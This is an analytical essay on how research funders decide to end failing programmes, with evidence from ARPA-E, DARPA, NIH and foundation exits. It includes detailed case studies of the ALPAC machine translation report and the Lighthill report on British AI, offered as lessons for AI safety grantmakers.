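# How funders end failing research programmes, and the lessons for AI safety grantmakers

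## How research programmes are funded, judged and ended

Governments, public agencies and private foundations pay for much of the world's research through programmes. A programme is a set of projects, each run by one team, that one funder supports to reach a stated goal. Many programmes fall short. Some attempt things nobody knows how to do, some lose to a competitor, and some continue after they are no longer needed. The funder then has to decide whether to continue the programme, change it or stop funding it, usually with incomplete evidence and other people's careers at stake. Funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research have faced this decision repeatedly since the 1960s, and their records are relevant to AI safety, a younger field where giving is now rising fast.

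### Who chooses the work and who steers it

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for new energy technology, might give one programme $30 million and divide it among ten teams at $3 million each, typically for three years (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, *Funding Breakthrough Research*, 2018). The agency can drop one team and keep the programme. It can also close the whole programme, which may end excellent work by several of the teams. Elsewhere in the department, as the US National Academies point out, "program" can mean an activity with no end date and a scope that shifts over the years. Such an activity can continue without anyone having to consider whether it should stop.

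Most public funders choose projects by peer review. Researchers submit proposals, experts score each one separately, and the agency funds them in ranked order until the money runs out, as Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers describe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) handles about 80,000 applications a year. After the award, researchers largely run the work themselves, and funders usually just let a disappointing grant expire.

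The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Pentagon founded in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, relies on programme managers, employees who choose, steer and can stop projects. They join from universities, companies or other parts of government for three to five years, design a programme, pick the teams, and receive progress reports every quarter. ARPA-E copied the model and added outside reviewers, whom its managers often overrule. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would not have been funded if average review scores had decided. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that these managers tended to favour proposals on which experts disagreed, with no significant loss in short-term performance. ARPA-E's managers also have a legal duty to recommend ending projects that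 fail to meet expectations. Using the agency's internal data, Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, found that managers often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance.

Steering scientists closely can reduce the impact of their work. Azoulay and colleagues cite evidence that Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists, who are free to change direction, publish more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose NIH grants fix their aims in advance. The institute's selection of scientists or its longer grants may explain part of the gap. DARPA has alternated between backing people, in the 1960s and 1990s, and insisting on deadlines, under George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s.

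### How a funder finds out whether a programme works

A milestone is a result that researchers agree with the funder to deliver by a set date. One DARPA programme manager explains in *The DARPA Model* that teams have to meet milestones for the programme to continue. A milestone is an exit criterion only if the funder has also written down, before spending the money, what will happen if the team misses it.

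Funders can set milestones only where they can measure progress. ARPA-E could require applicants to its battery programme to project a storage cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that anyone could set a similar target for the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, because there is no practical measure of how well scientists understand the brain. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) write in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that paying in stages suits projects that can start small and run quick tests, and they regard such projects as the exception in the natural sciences.

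Funders use outside reviewers because insiders have reasons to be optimistic about their programmes. For *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives*, Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman (2017) interviewed 30 leaders from 17 foundations. Several warned that grantees and the foundation's own staff tend to describe progress favourably to keep the funding going. Outside reviewers have interests too, because the people who know enough to judge a programme often compete with it for funds.

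Foundations also write theories of change, which explain how their grants are meant to achieve a goal, but these can become outdated. The Hewlett Foundation spent $24.7 million over seven years on reducing the risk of a nuclear disaster and set more than 100 targets, according to an evaluation in The Foundation Review's *Exit Strategies* (2017). World events then changed how much the targets mattered and how quickly anyone could reach them. The foundation and its evaluators decided not to simply count the targets met and missed, and they found progress in areas the theory of change hadn't mentioned. That was probably a fairer way to judge the grants, but it also shows how easily a funder can end up without a test that its programme could fail.

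### Five reasons why a programme may deserve to end

Suppose a foundation pays ten teams to develop a home test for lead in drinking water within five years, and the test must cost under five dollars. After three years, no team has a test on sale. There could be at least five different reasons for this.

| Reason | What happened | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is out of reach | No test at that price can detect such small amounts of lead | Drop the goal, pay the teams to publish why, and preserve tools that other chemists use |
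| The method does not work | Paper strips give false readings, but nobody has tried electrodes | Keep the goal and move the money to teams with another method |
| The programme is badly run | The directors quarrel and water samples arrive months late | Replace the directors and keep the chemists |
| Others have overtaken it | A company already sells an accurate test for four dollars | Stop soon and let the teams move to questions the company has ignored |
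| Nobody needs the result any more | The region has replaced its last lead pipes | Wind the work down, even if the tests are good |

A missed milestone looks much the same whether the cause is the chemistry, the paper strips or quarrelling directors, so a reviewer has to ask why the teams are late. If a company has reached the goal first, or the pipes are gone, the programme should close even though the teams may be meeting every milestone. The most damaging mistake is to conclude that the goal is impossible because one method failed, since the funder then abandons the electrodes as well as the paper strips.

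Funders hope to leave once they have met their goals, but that is seldom why they leave. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, lists other reasons: changed strategies, tighter budgets, shifting politics, new leaders and donors' decisions to spend down their endowments.

### Two ways to be wrong

A funder can end a programme that would have succeeded (a false stop) or keep paying for one that will not (a false continuation). False continuations are easier to notice because a failing programme leaves invoices, missed deadlines and an embarrassed official, whereas nobody can count the discoveries lost when a programme closes too early. The Good Science Project, an American group that wants to reform science funding, argues that programme officers suffer only for awards that look bad to others, and never for failing to make good ones.

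Franzoni and colleagues hypothesise that review panels behave like insurance agents, focusing on what can go wrong, and more so as grants get larger. Later evidence fits this. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after the panels had met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded, against an average success rate of 21.4%. Franzoni and Veugelers report that result and also describe a study of the most common NIH grant, in which projects whose first results showed signs of risk-taking had renewal rates 4% to 9.5% lower. Some of those refusals were presumably false stops, but no one can tell how many.

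People can notice false continuation and still fail to avoid it, though, and those who launched a project are slow to give it up. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied more than 10,000 drug-trial projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019, measuring unexpected delays against the planned end dates that companies filed. A late trial should not make a rational firm more willing to continue with a drug, and delay was unrelated to independent measures of the drug's quality. Yet when the delay was one standard deviation longer, firms were 4 percentage points less likely to end the project, compared with a usual termination rate of 31%. The pattern held when the delay came from crowded trial sites, which has little to do with the drug. It was twice as strong where the same chief executive had been in charge throughout the trial phase.

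These companies were spending their own money, and grantmakers may behave differently. The companies' persistence crowded out new drug projects, but it also made drugs for diseases without other treatments more likely to reach the market. Still, the result about chief executives is a reason not to let the person who started a programme decide alone whether it continues. DARPA's short terms may help because someone new takes over when a manager leaves, although the successor also has less reason to defend a good project in a bad year.

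### Why applicants overpromise

Grant applicants have to predict things they cannot know. In *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021) point out that most funders require timelines, milestones and expected results. Few applications succeed, and reviewers seem to favour projects that look certain to deliver, so some applicants propose work they have already partly done. Conix and his colleagues acknowledge that part of their argument rests on their own experience of academic life, because few people have measured these habits. They doubt that dropping the milestone requirement would change much, because applicants would still list milestones in the belief that they help.

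There is firmer evidence that strong language is rewarded. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in 13,520 funded and unfunded proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The predicted chance of funding rose from 11% to 21% as the share of such words grew, after allowing for the applicant's record and the field. Proposals to two US agencies showed a similar pattern. Proposals with more of these words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, but unusualness by itself had no significant link to funding. The foundation seems to have rewarded claims of novelty more than novelty itself, although this correlation cannot prove that the words swayed anyone.

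Chatbots now make polished proposals easy to write. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) describes a study in which proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were 4 percentage points more likely to win NIH money. These proposals were also more similar to work the agency had already funded. At the National Science Foundation, the other large US funder of academic research, AI use made no significant difference to the chance of winning funding.

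Funders reward big promises partly because they have to make promises themselves. An ARPA-E manager must persuade the agency's leaders to back a programme before any team applies, and public agencies answer to politicians who want results they can point to. Panel members may also fear that their own scheme will lose support if its results are modest. The programme's founding document may therefore contain the inflated promise, so that no single team can be blamed for it, and a programme may fail by that standard while most of its projects do respectable work.

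### Ways of ending

The quietest form of exit is non-renewal, in which the grant expires and the funder does not offer another. Early termination ends a project or programme before its agreed date and requires a contract that allows it. In a restructuring, the funder keeps the budget but changes the goals, the leaders or the projects. A spin-off moves the work and its people to a company, a university or another funder.

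Funders can soften any of these exits. A tie-off grant is a last payment that gives a grantee time to finish or to find other money. When the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropy, reorganised in 2021, it expected to spend $400 million on such grants and offered up to 18 months of support, according to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article on how foundations end their funding. A core grant is smaller than the main funding and continues after it ends, to keep a team, tool or dataset together. Without such help, an exit can cause collateral damage, meaning harm to sound work, people or neighbouring fields.

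Little is known about how much damage exits usually do. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy sent a survey to 407 foundations and nonprofits for *Foundation Exits* (2019), and 10.6% replied. Practitioners consistently advise funders to plan the exit when they design the programme, and to keep talking about it. Hewlett extended its nuclear work several times until staff and grantees lost sight of the end date, and the exit disappointed both. A representative of the Mott Foundation told Cao Yu and colleagues that a funder may answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but should never say "maybe".

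### AI safety research and the choice of cases

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to make them do what people intend, and design controls for when they do not. Foundations, wealthy individuals, governments and AI companies pay for this work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, pooled money with several philanthropies in the AI Safety Fund. The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund and reserved the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of donors, expects giving in 2026 to far exceed that of 2025. It also finds that the large donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for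 a long time.

These donors can learn from eight earlier decisions. They concern American machine translation in the 1960s, British AI research in the 1970s, two DARPA programmes, Japan's Fifth Generation computers, Europe's Human Brain Project, the MacArthur Foundation's grants on nuclear security and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. In each case, records show who decided and on what grounds. The records are unusually good for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, whose historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, are the only academics Azoulay and colleagues know of who have had access to the agency's archives. Some funders withdrew, while others kept the budget and rebuilt the programme. Several of the cases are part of the history of the "AI winters", periods in which funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply.

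Choosing well-documented cases favours large, public programmes that people argued over. It leaves out small grants that funders quietly let lapse, which is probably the most common way for funding to end.

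## Machine translation in the United States and the ALPAC report

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1947 that the new electronic computers might translate languages. On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating simple Russian sentences into English. Over the next decade, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid universities and companies to develop machine translation, mainly because they wanted to read Soviet science. By the early 1960s, the machines produced rough English translations, which usually went to a human editor before anyone relied on them.

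### The committee and its test

The three agencies formed a joint group to coordinate their spending, and the group soon wanted outside advice. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the NSF's director, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) received $59,000 from its sponsors and first met in April 1964. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), came out two and a half years later.

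John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who wrote a similarly sceptical letter about speech recognition in 1969, chaired the committee. The other members included a linguist, a psychologist, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), a reassessment thirty years later, Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with the field's progress. Several active machine translation researchers gave evidence, but none was a member.

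The committee held that an agency could justify paying for such research if the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or if the work clearly promised to cut costs soon, improve performance substantially or meet an operational need. Since the agencies had mostly paid for machine translation for practical reasons, the committee judged it on the second ground alone and kept the first for linguistics. This reflected the sponsors' motives fairly, but it decided much of the outcome in advance, because a young technology will often cost more than an established trade. The committee chose this test after ten years of spending, and cited no milestone or exit criterion that sponsors and researchers had agreed beforehand.

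### Whether anyone was short of translations

The committee looked at human translators first and found more of them than the government could use. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that hired specialists to translate at home, had about 4,000 people under contract and used some 300 in a typical month. Around 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington. The committee had met no intelligence organisation that wanted more money for human translation. It also thought that scientists who needed to read a lot of Russian could learn to do so in their own field in 200 hours or less.

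The government spent about $13 million a year on all translation, so even an excellent machine could save only part of a small budget. This was probably the committee's strongest argument, because it did not depend on how good the machines were. But it assumed that demand would stay the same if translation became much faster or cheaper. Requests for one free translation service were five times what it could supply, but the committee did not accept this as evidence of a shortage, reasoning that people always want more of anything free.

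### Carroll's experiment

To measure translation quality, the committee's psychologist compared six English versions of a Russian book on cybernetics, three by people and three by machines (Carroll, 1966, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*). He picked 144 sentences at random from four passages and shuffled them, and each rater saw only one version of each sentence. Half of the 36 raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian, and the other half read Russian well.

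Each rater first scored a sentence for intelligibility, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear), and timed himself with a stopwatch. He then read the Russian original, or in the students' case a careful English translation of it, and scored how much it added to what he had understood. A high score on this second scale meant low fidelity, because the original added more when the translation had lost or distorted the meaning.

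The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. The six versions ranked in almost the same order on fidelity. Individual sentences varied widely, and a few of the machine-translated ones were indistinguishable from human work. One machine printed several possible meanings of a word for the reader to choose from, so its worst output included the phrase "the automatic/slot mach. machine".

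The experiment established that the human translations were clearly better, but it is weaker evidence on reading speed. Carroll found that machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read. However, his raters were reading single sentences out of context and scoring them as they went. A study by the American Institutes for Research tested readers on whole documents and found that those given unedited machine output were only 21% slower, although their comprehension was 25% to 29% lower. The committee reported both results and used the doubled reading time in its cost calculation.

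### Editing and delivery

Human editors could correct the machine's output, which was called post-editing. The committee asked 23 translators to translate one excerpt from the cybernetics book and to post-edit a machine version of another. On average they did both at 8.7 words a minute. The four fastest translators produced 34% less when post-editing, and the four slowest produced 37% more. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six saw no difference and one was undecided between easier and the same.

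Hutchins objects that the committee's main text stressed the negative side of this split result and quoted at length a translator who had found editing as slow as starting afresh. The experiment shows mainly that post-editing wastes a good translator's time and helps a slow one. The government therefore had little reason to buy machines while capable translators were asking for work, but an employer who could find only slow translators might have decided differently.

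Machine translation looked slower than human translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, whose computer handled about 100,000 Russian words a day, took 109 days on average to deliver a document. Outside contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, or about 75 days for a typical 8,000-word document. JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. These times are weak evidence about the computer's speed, though, because the Division's delays came from editing, production and queues between stages. It could deliver urgent documents in 44 days. Its edited translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from contractors and about $22 from JPRS. Editing and page assembly made up more than 70% of the Division's costs.

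### The cost of slow reading

The agencies could save most of that money by giving readers the unedited output, but then every reader would lose time. The committee estimated the saving S, in dollars per 1,000 words, as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the hourly cost of a reader, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours needed to read 1,000 words from the machine and from a human. It put human translation by JPRS at $21.60 and unedited machine translation at $7.63, so the machine started with an advantage of $13.97. Readers cost $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours for the machine's text instead of 0.08, which took 80 cents off the advantage for each reader. The saving disappeared between the 17th and the 18th reader, a figure that Hutchins rounds up to 20.

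The calculation contains two slips. The costs are per 1,000 Russian words and the reading times per 1,000 English words, but 1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 in English, so each reader loses more time than the committee allowed. The hourly cost is also too high, because a salary of $12,000 over 220 working days comes to about $55 a day, where the committee used $60. Correcting both slips makes less difference than the choice of reading study:

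| Assumption | Readers at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|
| The committee's figures | 17 to 18 |
| Costs and reading times for the same text | 12 to 13 |
| Also with a reader's hour at $9.09 | 14 to 15 |
| Also with reading 21% longer instead of twice as long | about 68 |

The committee thought the exact figure hardly mattered, because one agency routinely made 175 copies of nine translations out of ten. But copies can go unread, and the committee wanted research into translations that nobody read. Its worked example is also inconsistent. The committee assumed an agency whose 50 analysts each read 1,000 words a day, and multiplied this out to 11 million words a year, so each word had exactly one reader. With one reader, machine translation saves $13.17 per 1,000 words under the committee's formula, or roughly $145,000 a year. The committee instead used the figure of 175 copies and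 arrived at a yearly loss of $1.26 million, more than the $800,000 it would have cost to employ all 50 analysts.

The formula also favours machine translation in one respect, because it leaves out the cost of misunderstanding, and people understood the machine's text less well than a human translation. The committee offered its cost estimates "with diffidence" and asked for better ones. The estimates support a narrower conclusion than the committee drew, which is that unedited output was poor value for widely read documents but possibly good value for a specialist who wanted to know quickly what a paper contained.

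### What the committee left out

Some scientists were already using machine translation in that way. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, spoke to an official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists had regularly used unedited translations from Russian over the previous two years. The official said the service was no cheaper than human translation but much quicker. Nobody from Oak Ridge is on the committee's list of witnesses. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, complained that the committee had not talked to his group either. He also predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years, which proved far too optimistic.

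The committee printed four recent machine translations of an article on space biology beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, such as "They prepare ammonite", and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. The designers had built the 1954 system to handle a small set of chosen sentences, whereas the later systems had to translate whatever the article contained. Hutchins points out that two of the four later systems were still prototypes, which the committee did not mention. The comparison helps explain how the sponsors came to expect too much from the early results, which the committee called "deceptively encouraging", but it is poor evidence that machine translation had got worse over ten years of research.

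The committee's best-remembered figure, $20 million of government money over ten years, was also too high. Hutchins found that the list of grants included $59,000 for the committee itself, about $100,000 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1.36 million for linguistic research in Pennsylvania that hardly anyone regarded as machine translation. He also thinks that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's grants may have been spent on computer equipment. He estimates that the true total was $12 million to $13 million, and still considers the results a poor return on that money. The committee had warned that the sponsors themselves decided what to count.

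More seriously, the committee overlooked needs outside the US government. It considered machine translation only for Russian documents that American officials and scientists wanted to read in English, but exporters need to translate their manuals into their customers' languages. In *A Survey of Machine Translation*, Slocum (1985) reported that machines translated about half a million pages in 1984, and he thought exporters' needs had done most to revive interest in the field.

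### What it recommended and what the agencies did

The committee still recommended funding practical improvements to translation, including computer tools for human translators. A West German military office had tested one such tool, a glossary that a computer printed for each text, and found that translators needed 66% more time on average without it. The committee also wanted the agencies to support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, whether or not it helped translators.

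Harvey Brooks, whose Academy committee reviewed the report, wrote in a covering letter that people feared it might end support for computational linguistics too. He attached a statement by Pierce, who asked the NSF to fund four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each. Pierce argued that the work had to be large in scale because miniature models of language had misled researchers before. He wanted to restructure the research around a different goal and fund it at $2.5 million to $3 million a year, more than the $2 million a year that the government had spent on machine translation by ALPAC's own generous count.

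According to Slocum, the agencies adopted the committee's recommendations except the additional money for computational linguistics. They could carry out the advice to stop by letting grants expire, whereas the centres Pierce proposed needed somebody at the NSF to find new money and defend it. By 1973 only three government-funded machine translation projects remained in the United States, and by late 1975 there were none.

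The decline began before the report. Projects at the universities of Michigan and Washington had ended in 1962, and the Georgetown project had received no funding after 1963. Harvard's project ended in 1964, and *Machine Translation in North America* gives the same year for Berkeley's. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $600,000 in 1963, jumped to $2 million for one year, and fell again. The NSF, however, was still making large grants in 1964 and 1965. This may explain why accounts from people who lived through the cuts differ. Nelson wrote in 1967 that sponsors had been reducing their support for four or five years, while Winfred Lehmann, whose project at the University of Texas depended on NSF grants, recalls in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding stopped abruptly after the committee reported.

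### What survived

Harry Josselson's group at Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the Texas project until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas work in 1978. The Georgetown system, which the committee had criticised by name, ran at Oak Ridge until at least 1979 and at Euratom, the European nuclear research body, until 1976. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) reports that scientists at both places chose machine translation when they could have had a human translator.

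The committee's examples of poor machine translation included a sample from Computer Concepts, a company Peter Toma set up after leaving the Georgetown project in 1962. In it, mice appeared as "meeth" and many Russian words were left untranslated. Hutchins believes the sample came from an early version of SYSTRAN, which became the most successful system to survive the report. SYSTRAN replaced the Air Force's machine in 1970 and the Georgetown system at Euratom in 1976. While American research agencies would not fund machine translation, private firms and foreign governments kept developing it, with work continuing in Canada, France and Germany (Hutchins 2014).

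According to Lehmann, the NSF paid no further attention to machine translation until 1985, when it co-sponsored a conference at Colgate University. By the early 1990s DARPA was running its own machine translation programme. Its evaluators scored the systems for fluency and adequacy (White 1993), which are close to Carroll's measures of intelligibility and fidelity.

### Right about quality, wrong in effect

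The committee was right that nobody was about to deliver good automatic translation of general scientific texts. Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had told Pierce that machine translation served no useful purpose without editing and that the basic knowledge it needed did not yet exist. Ten years later, Troike thought the verdict "not strictly justified", given the satisfied users, but called the funding cut "timely" because the existing projects had largely used up the possibilities then available. Continuing to fund all of them would probably have been a false continuation.

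The harm came from people misreading the ALPAC report. The committee never claimed that machine translation was impossible, and wrote that it was wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science". Yet other scientists and the public concluded that the whole idea had failed, and Hutchins remembers that for years afterwards an interest in it was something to keep quiet about. This discouraged people whose work had nothing to do with the Russian-to-English systems that the committee had examined.

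The loss of Pierce's centres looks most like a false stop, though nobody can show what they would have found. The committee expected progress to come from linguistic theory and did not foresee the methods that later made machine translation widely useful, which drew on statistics from very large collections of text. But Pierce did want researchers to work with large dictionaries and bodies of text, and to develop better ways for computers to handle them. The NSF could have tried his plan at one university for $700,000 a year.

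## British AI research and the Lighthill report

The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main funder of science at British universities. In 1971 it asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, to assess AI research. Lighthill worked alone, came from outside the field and covered all of it in two months, whereas ALPAC had included two former machine translation researchers and had examined a single use of computers. Many British AI researchers hold him responsible for an AI winter that lasted about ten years.

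### Why the Council wanted a review

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, started a small AI group at Edinburgh University in 1963. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved from Cambridge in 1967 to join him, and a large SRC grant helped set up their joint department. Michie wanted to work out how to design intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand how people think.

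The department did good work. Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall designed POP-2, a programming language that much of British AI research later relied on, and by 1973 a robot called Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. But the founders disagreed about what AI research was for and competed for computer time. Gregory, who had handled much of the department's routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. The university then split the department into smaller ones under a steering committee, and the quarrels continued.

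According to Howe's *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), the Council commissioned the review because it had heard about these quarrels. Howe had taken over Gregory's group and saw the quarrels at first hand. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, gives more weight to the Council's doubts about results and to the price of American computers, which both Edinburgh and Sussex wanted. Edinburgh was asking for a DEC-10, which most American AI researchers used, because British groups could not otherwise run the Americans' programs. Lighthill himself said, more blandly, that the Council was receiving more and more applications and needed a general view of the field.

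These problems called for different remedies. The university could deal with quarrelling professors, and the Council could decide about a computer by asking who would use it and for what. Lighthill instead gave a verdict on whether AI made sense as a science, which neither remedy required.

### Thirty-nine days

Brian Flowers, the Council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's and Michie's papers to reconstruct what followed. Lighthill wrote and talked to researchers over the winter, and finished his report in July 1972. He estimated that the work took 39 whole days and charged £12.60 a day, £491.40 in total.

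Agar's most important finding is that the Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on a report that it presented as independent. Bushell calls the steer strong. It is hard to know how much it mattered, because Lighthill might have reached the same conclusions without it. Agar shows that throughout his career Lighthill believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems. In the early 1950s he held back for sixteen months a paper that founded a new branch of acoustics, so that he could rewrite it for aircraft engine designers. The Council could therefore have made a fair guess at how he would judge research into the general principles of intelligence.

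Lighthill thanked about fifty people for their help, among them the leading American researchers. Michie objected that Lighthill had read the Americans' work but never asked for their opinions, although the United States was spending at least twenty times as much on AI as Britain. He also complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robots.

The Council also had advice from a panel of computing specialists, which in 1972 recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, a heading that included robotics and computer vision. Longuet-Higgins thought the panel's reasoning was poor and said it had grouped unrelated subjects together merely because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought. The Council therefore had one report from people with an interest in the field and another from an outsider with a known preference for applied work. In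 the exchange recorded in *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* (Sparck Jones and Lam, 1990), Martin Lam defended the choice of an outsider, arguing that when expert reviewers are at a loss, officials have to help settle the question because the insiders are arguing their own case.

The Council published Lighthill's report early in 1973 with four replies, and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the whole volume. In June the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution between Lighthill, Michie, Gregory and the American computer scientist John McCarthy. Few funders give their critics so much space, but Lighthill had removed all his specific comments on British research from the published version, so outsiders could not check the judgements that mattered most to the Council's grants.

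### Automation, brains and the bridge between them

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for particular purposes such as reading handwriting or assembling products. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system, and included models of memory, vision and language. Category B, for "bridge" and "building robots", covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, for example by stacking coloured blocks or playing chess. Lighthill thought this work was justified mainly by what it could contribute to automation and the study of the brain.

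Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation. A program called DENDRAL could work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements because its designers had given it a great deal of knowledge about chemistry. AI researchers had also developed programming languages that proved useful in other fields. But ordinary engineering was often ahead. Britain's air safety authority had certified an automatic landing system, built without any AI, after demanding proof that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Lighthill considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and he cited the ALPAC report as proof that machine translation had failed.

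Computer models of the nervous system had helped psychologists to discard theories that could not be made to work. Robots were the great disappointment, and needed a lot of computing time just to tell simple objects apart. Engineers were struggling to give them hand-eye coordination, which Lighthill compared to what an octopus can learn. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like a good English club player.

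Lighthill's categories decided much of the argument in advance, as ALPAC's choice of test had done. If the only purpose of basic AI research is to help engineers and brain scientists, it fails as soon as they manage without it. Michie had drawn a similar map for the Council in 1964, a dumbbell with computing at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

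Lighthill expected AI to split over the next 25 years, with automation joining engineering and brain modelling joining biology. He expected work bridging the two to lose funding as its prestige fell. He made no costed recommendations and left decisions on projects to the Council's committees. He refused to write a summary, because he thought such a report was valuable only to people who read all of it. The Council had no exit criterion for AI before he started, and he did not supply one.

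### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill identified one general cause of the disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by trying sequences of steps soon has too many to try. If it has n options at each step and needs r steps, there are n^r possible sequences. The table shows how long a computer would need to try them all at 1,000 a second.

| Options at each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
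|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 | 100 seconds | 116 days |
| 20 | 53 minutes | about 325 years |

A program that knows more facts usually has more options to consider, so adding knowledge can make a blind search much slower. Faster computers hardly help, because with ten options at each step, a machine a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time.

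Programmers dealt with this by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually point in a sensible direction. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who replied to Lighthill, gave the example of looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked "SRC". A heuristic that rules out eight options in ten at every step would cut the search in the table from 116 days to one second. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked, but objected that people had to supply them separately for each narrow subject, so the intelligence belonged to the programmer. He thought a general-purpose problem-solving program was as remote as ever.

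In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had briefly hoped for too much from general theorem-proving methods. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued that the purpose of basic AI research was to work out how to express and combine heuristics, and that nobody could yet know how far this work would go. Needham mostly sided with Lighthill but named one general principle that researchers had already found, a theorem about heuristic search.

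Lighthill's argument against blind search was sound, but his argument against basic research was much weaker. He showed that programs needed heuristics, but not that programs could never learn them. He was right about timing, though. He reported that researchers generally expected no highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge before the end of the century, and none appeared.

### Winograd's program

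Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the hardest case for Lighthill, and he added a postscript about it. Winograd had written a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out instructions to move them, queried instructions that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done. Some researchers told Lighthill that the thesis had restored their faith in AI as a single field.

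Lighthill called Winograd's thesis "a triumph of human intelligence" and, unlike most papers on AI, a pleasure to read. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about a table of blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider subject. He thought the thesis mattered most for the study of how people use language, and warned against drawing broad conclusions from a single success.

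Sutherland thought this remark particularly out of place. Winograd had drawn on ten years of basic research, including PLANNER, a programming language developed by someone else, so Lighthill's best example of good work had come out of the category he wanted to write off. Lighthill could answer that the program's success still depended on knowledge of one tiny world, and nobody in 1973 had a program that could prove him wrong.

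### Does AI have aims of its own?

Sutherland kept Lighthill's labels A, B and C but made B stand for "basic". In his view, basic AI research investigated how any mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not it was cheap to build or resembled a brain. An engineer who has to land an aircraft should choose the cheapest reliable system, and a psychologist has to reproduce human mistakes, so neither has much reason to look for general principles. Sutherland also defended robots, because a machine with a camera has to cope with messy pictures that a programmer would otherwise tidy up without noticing.

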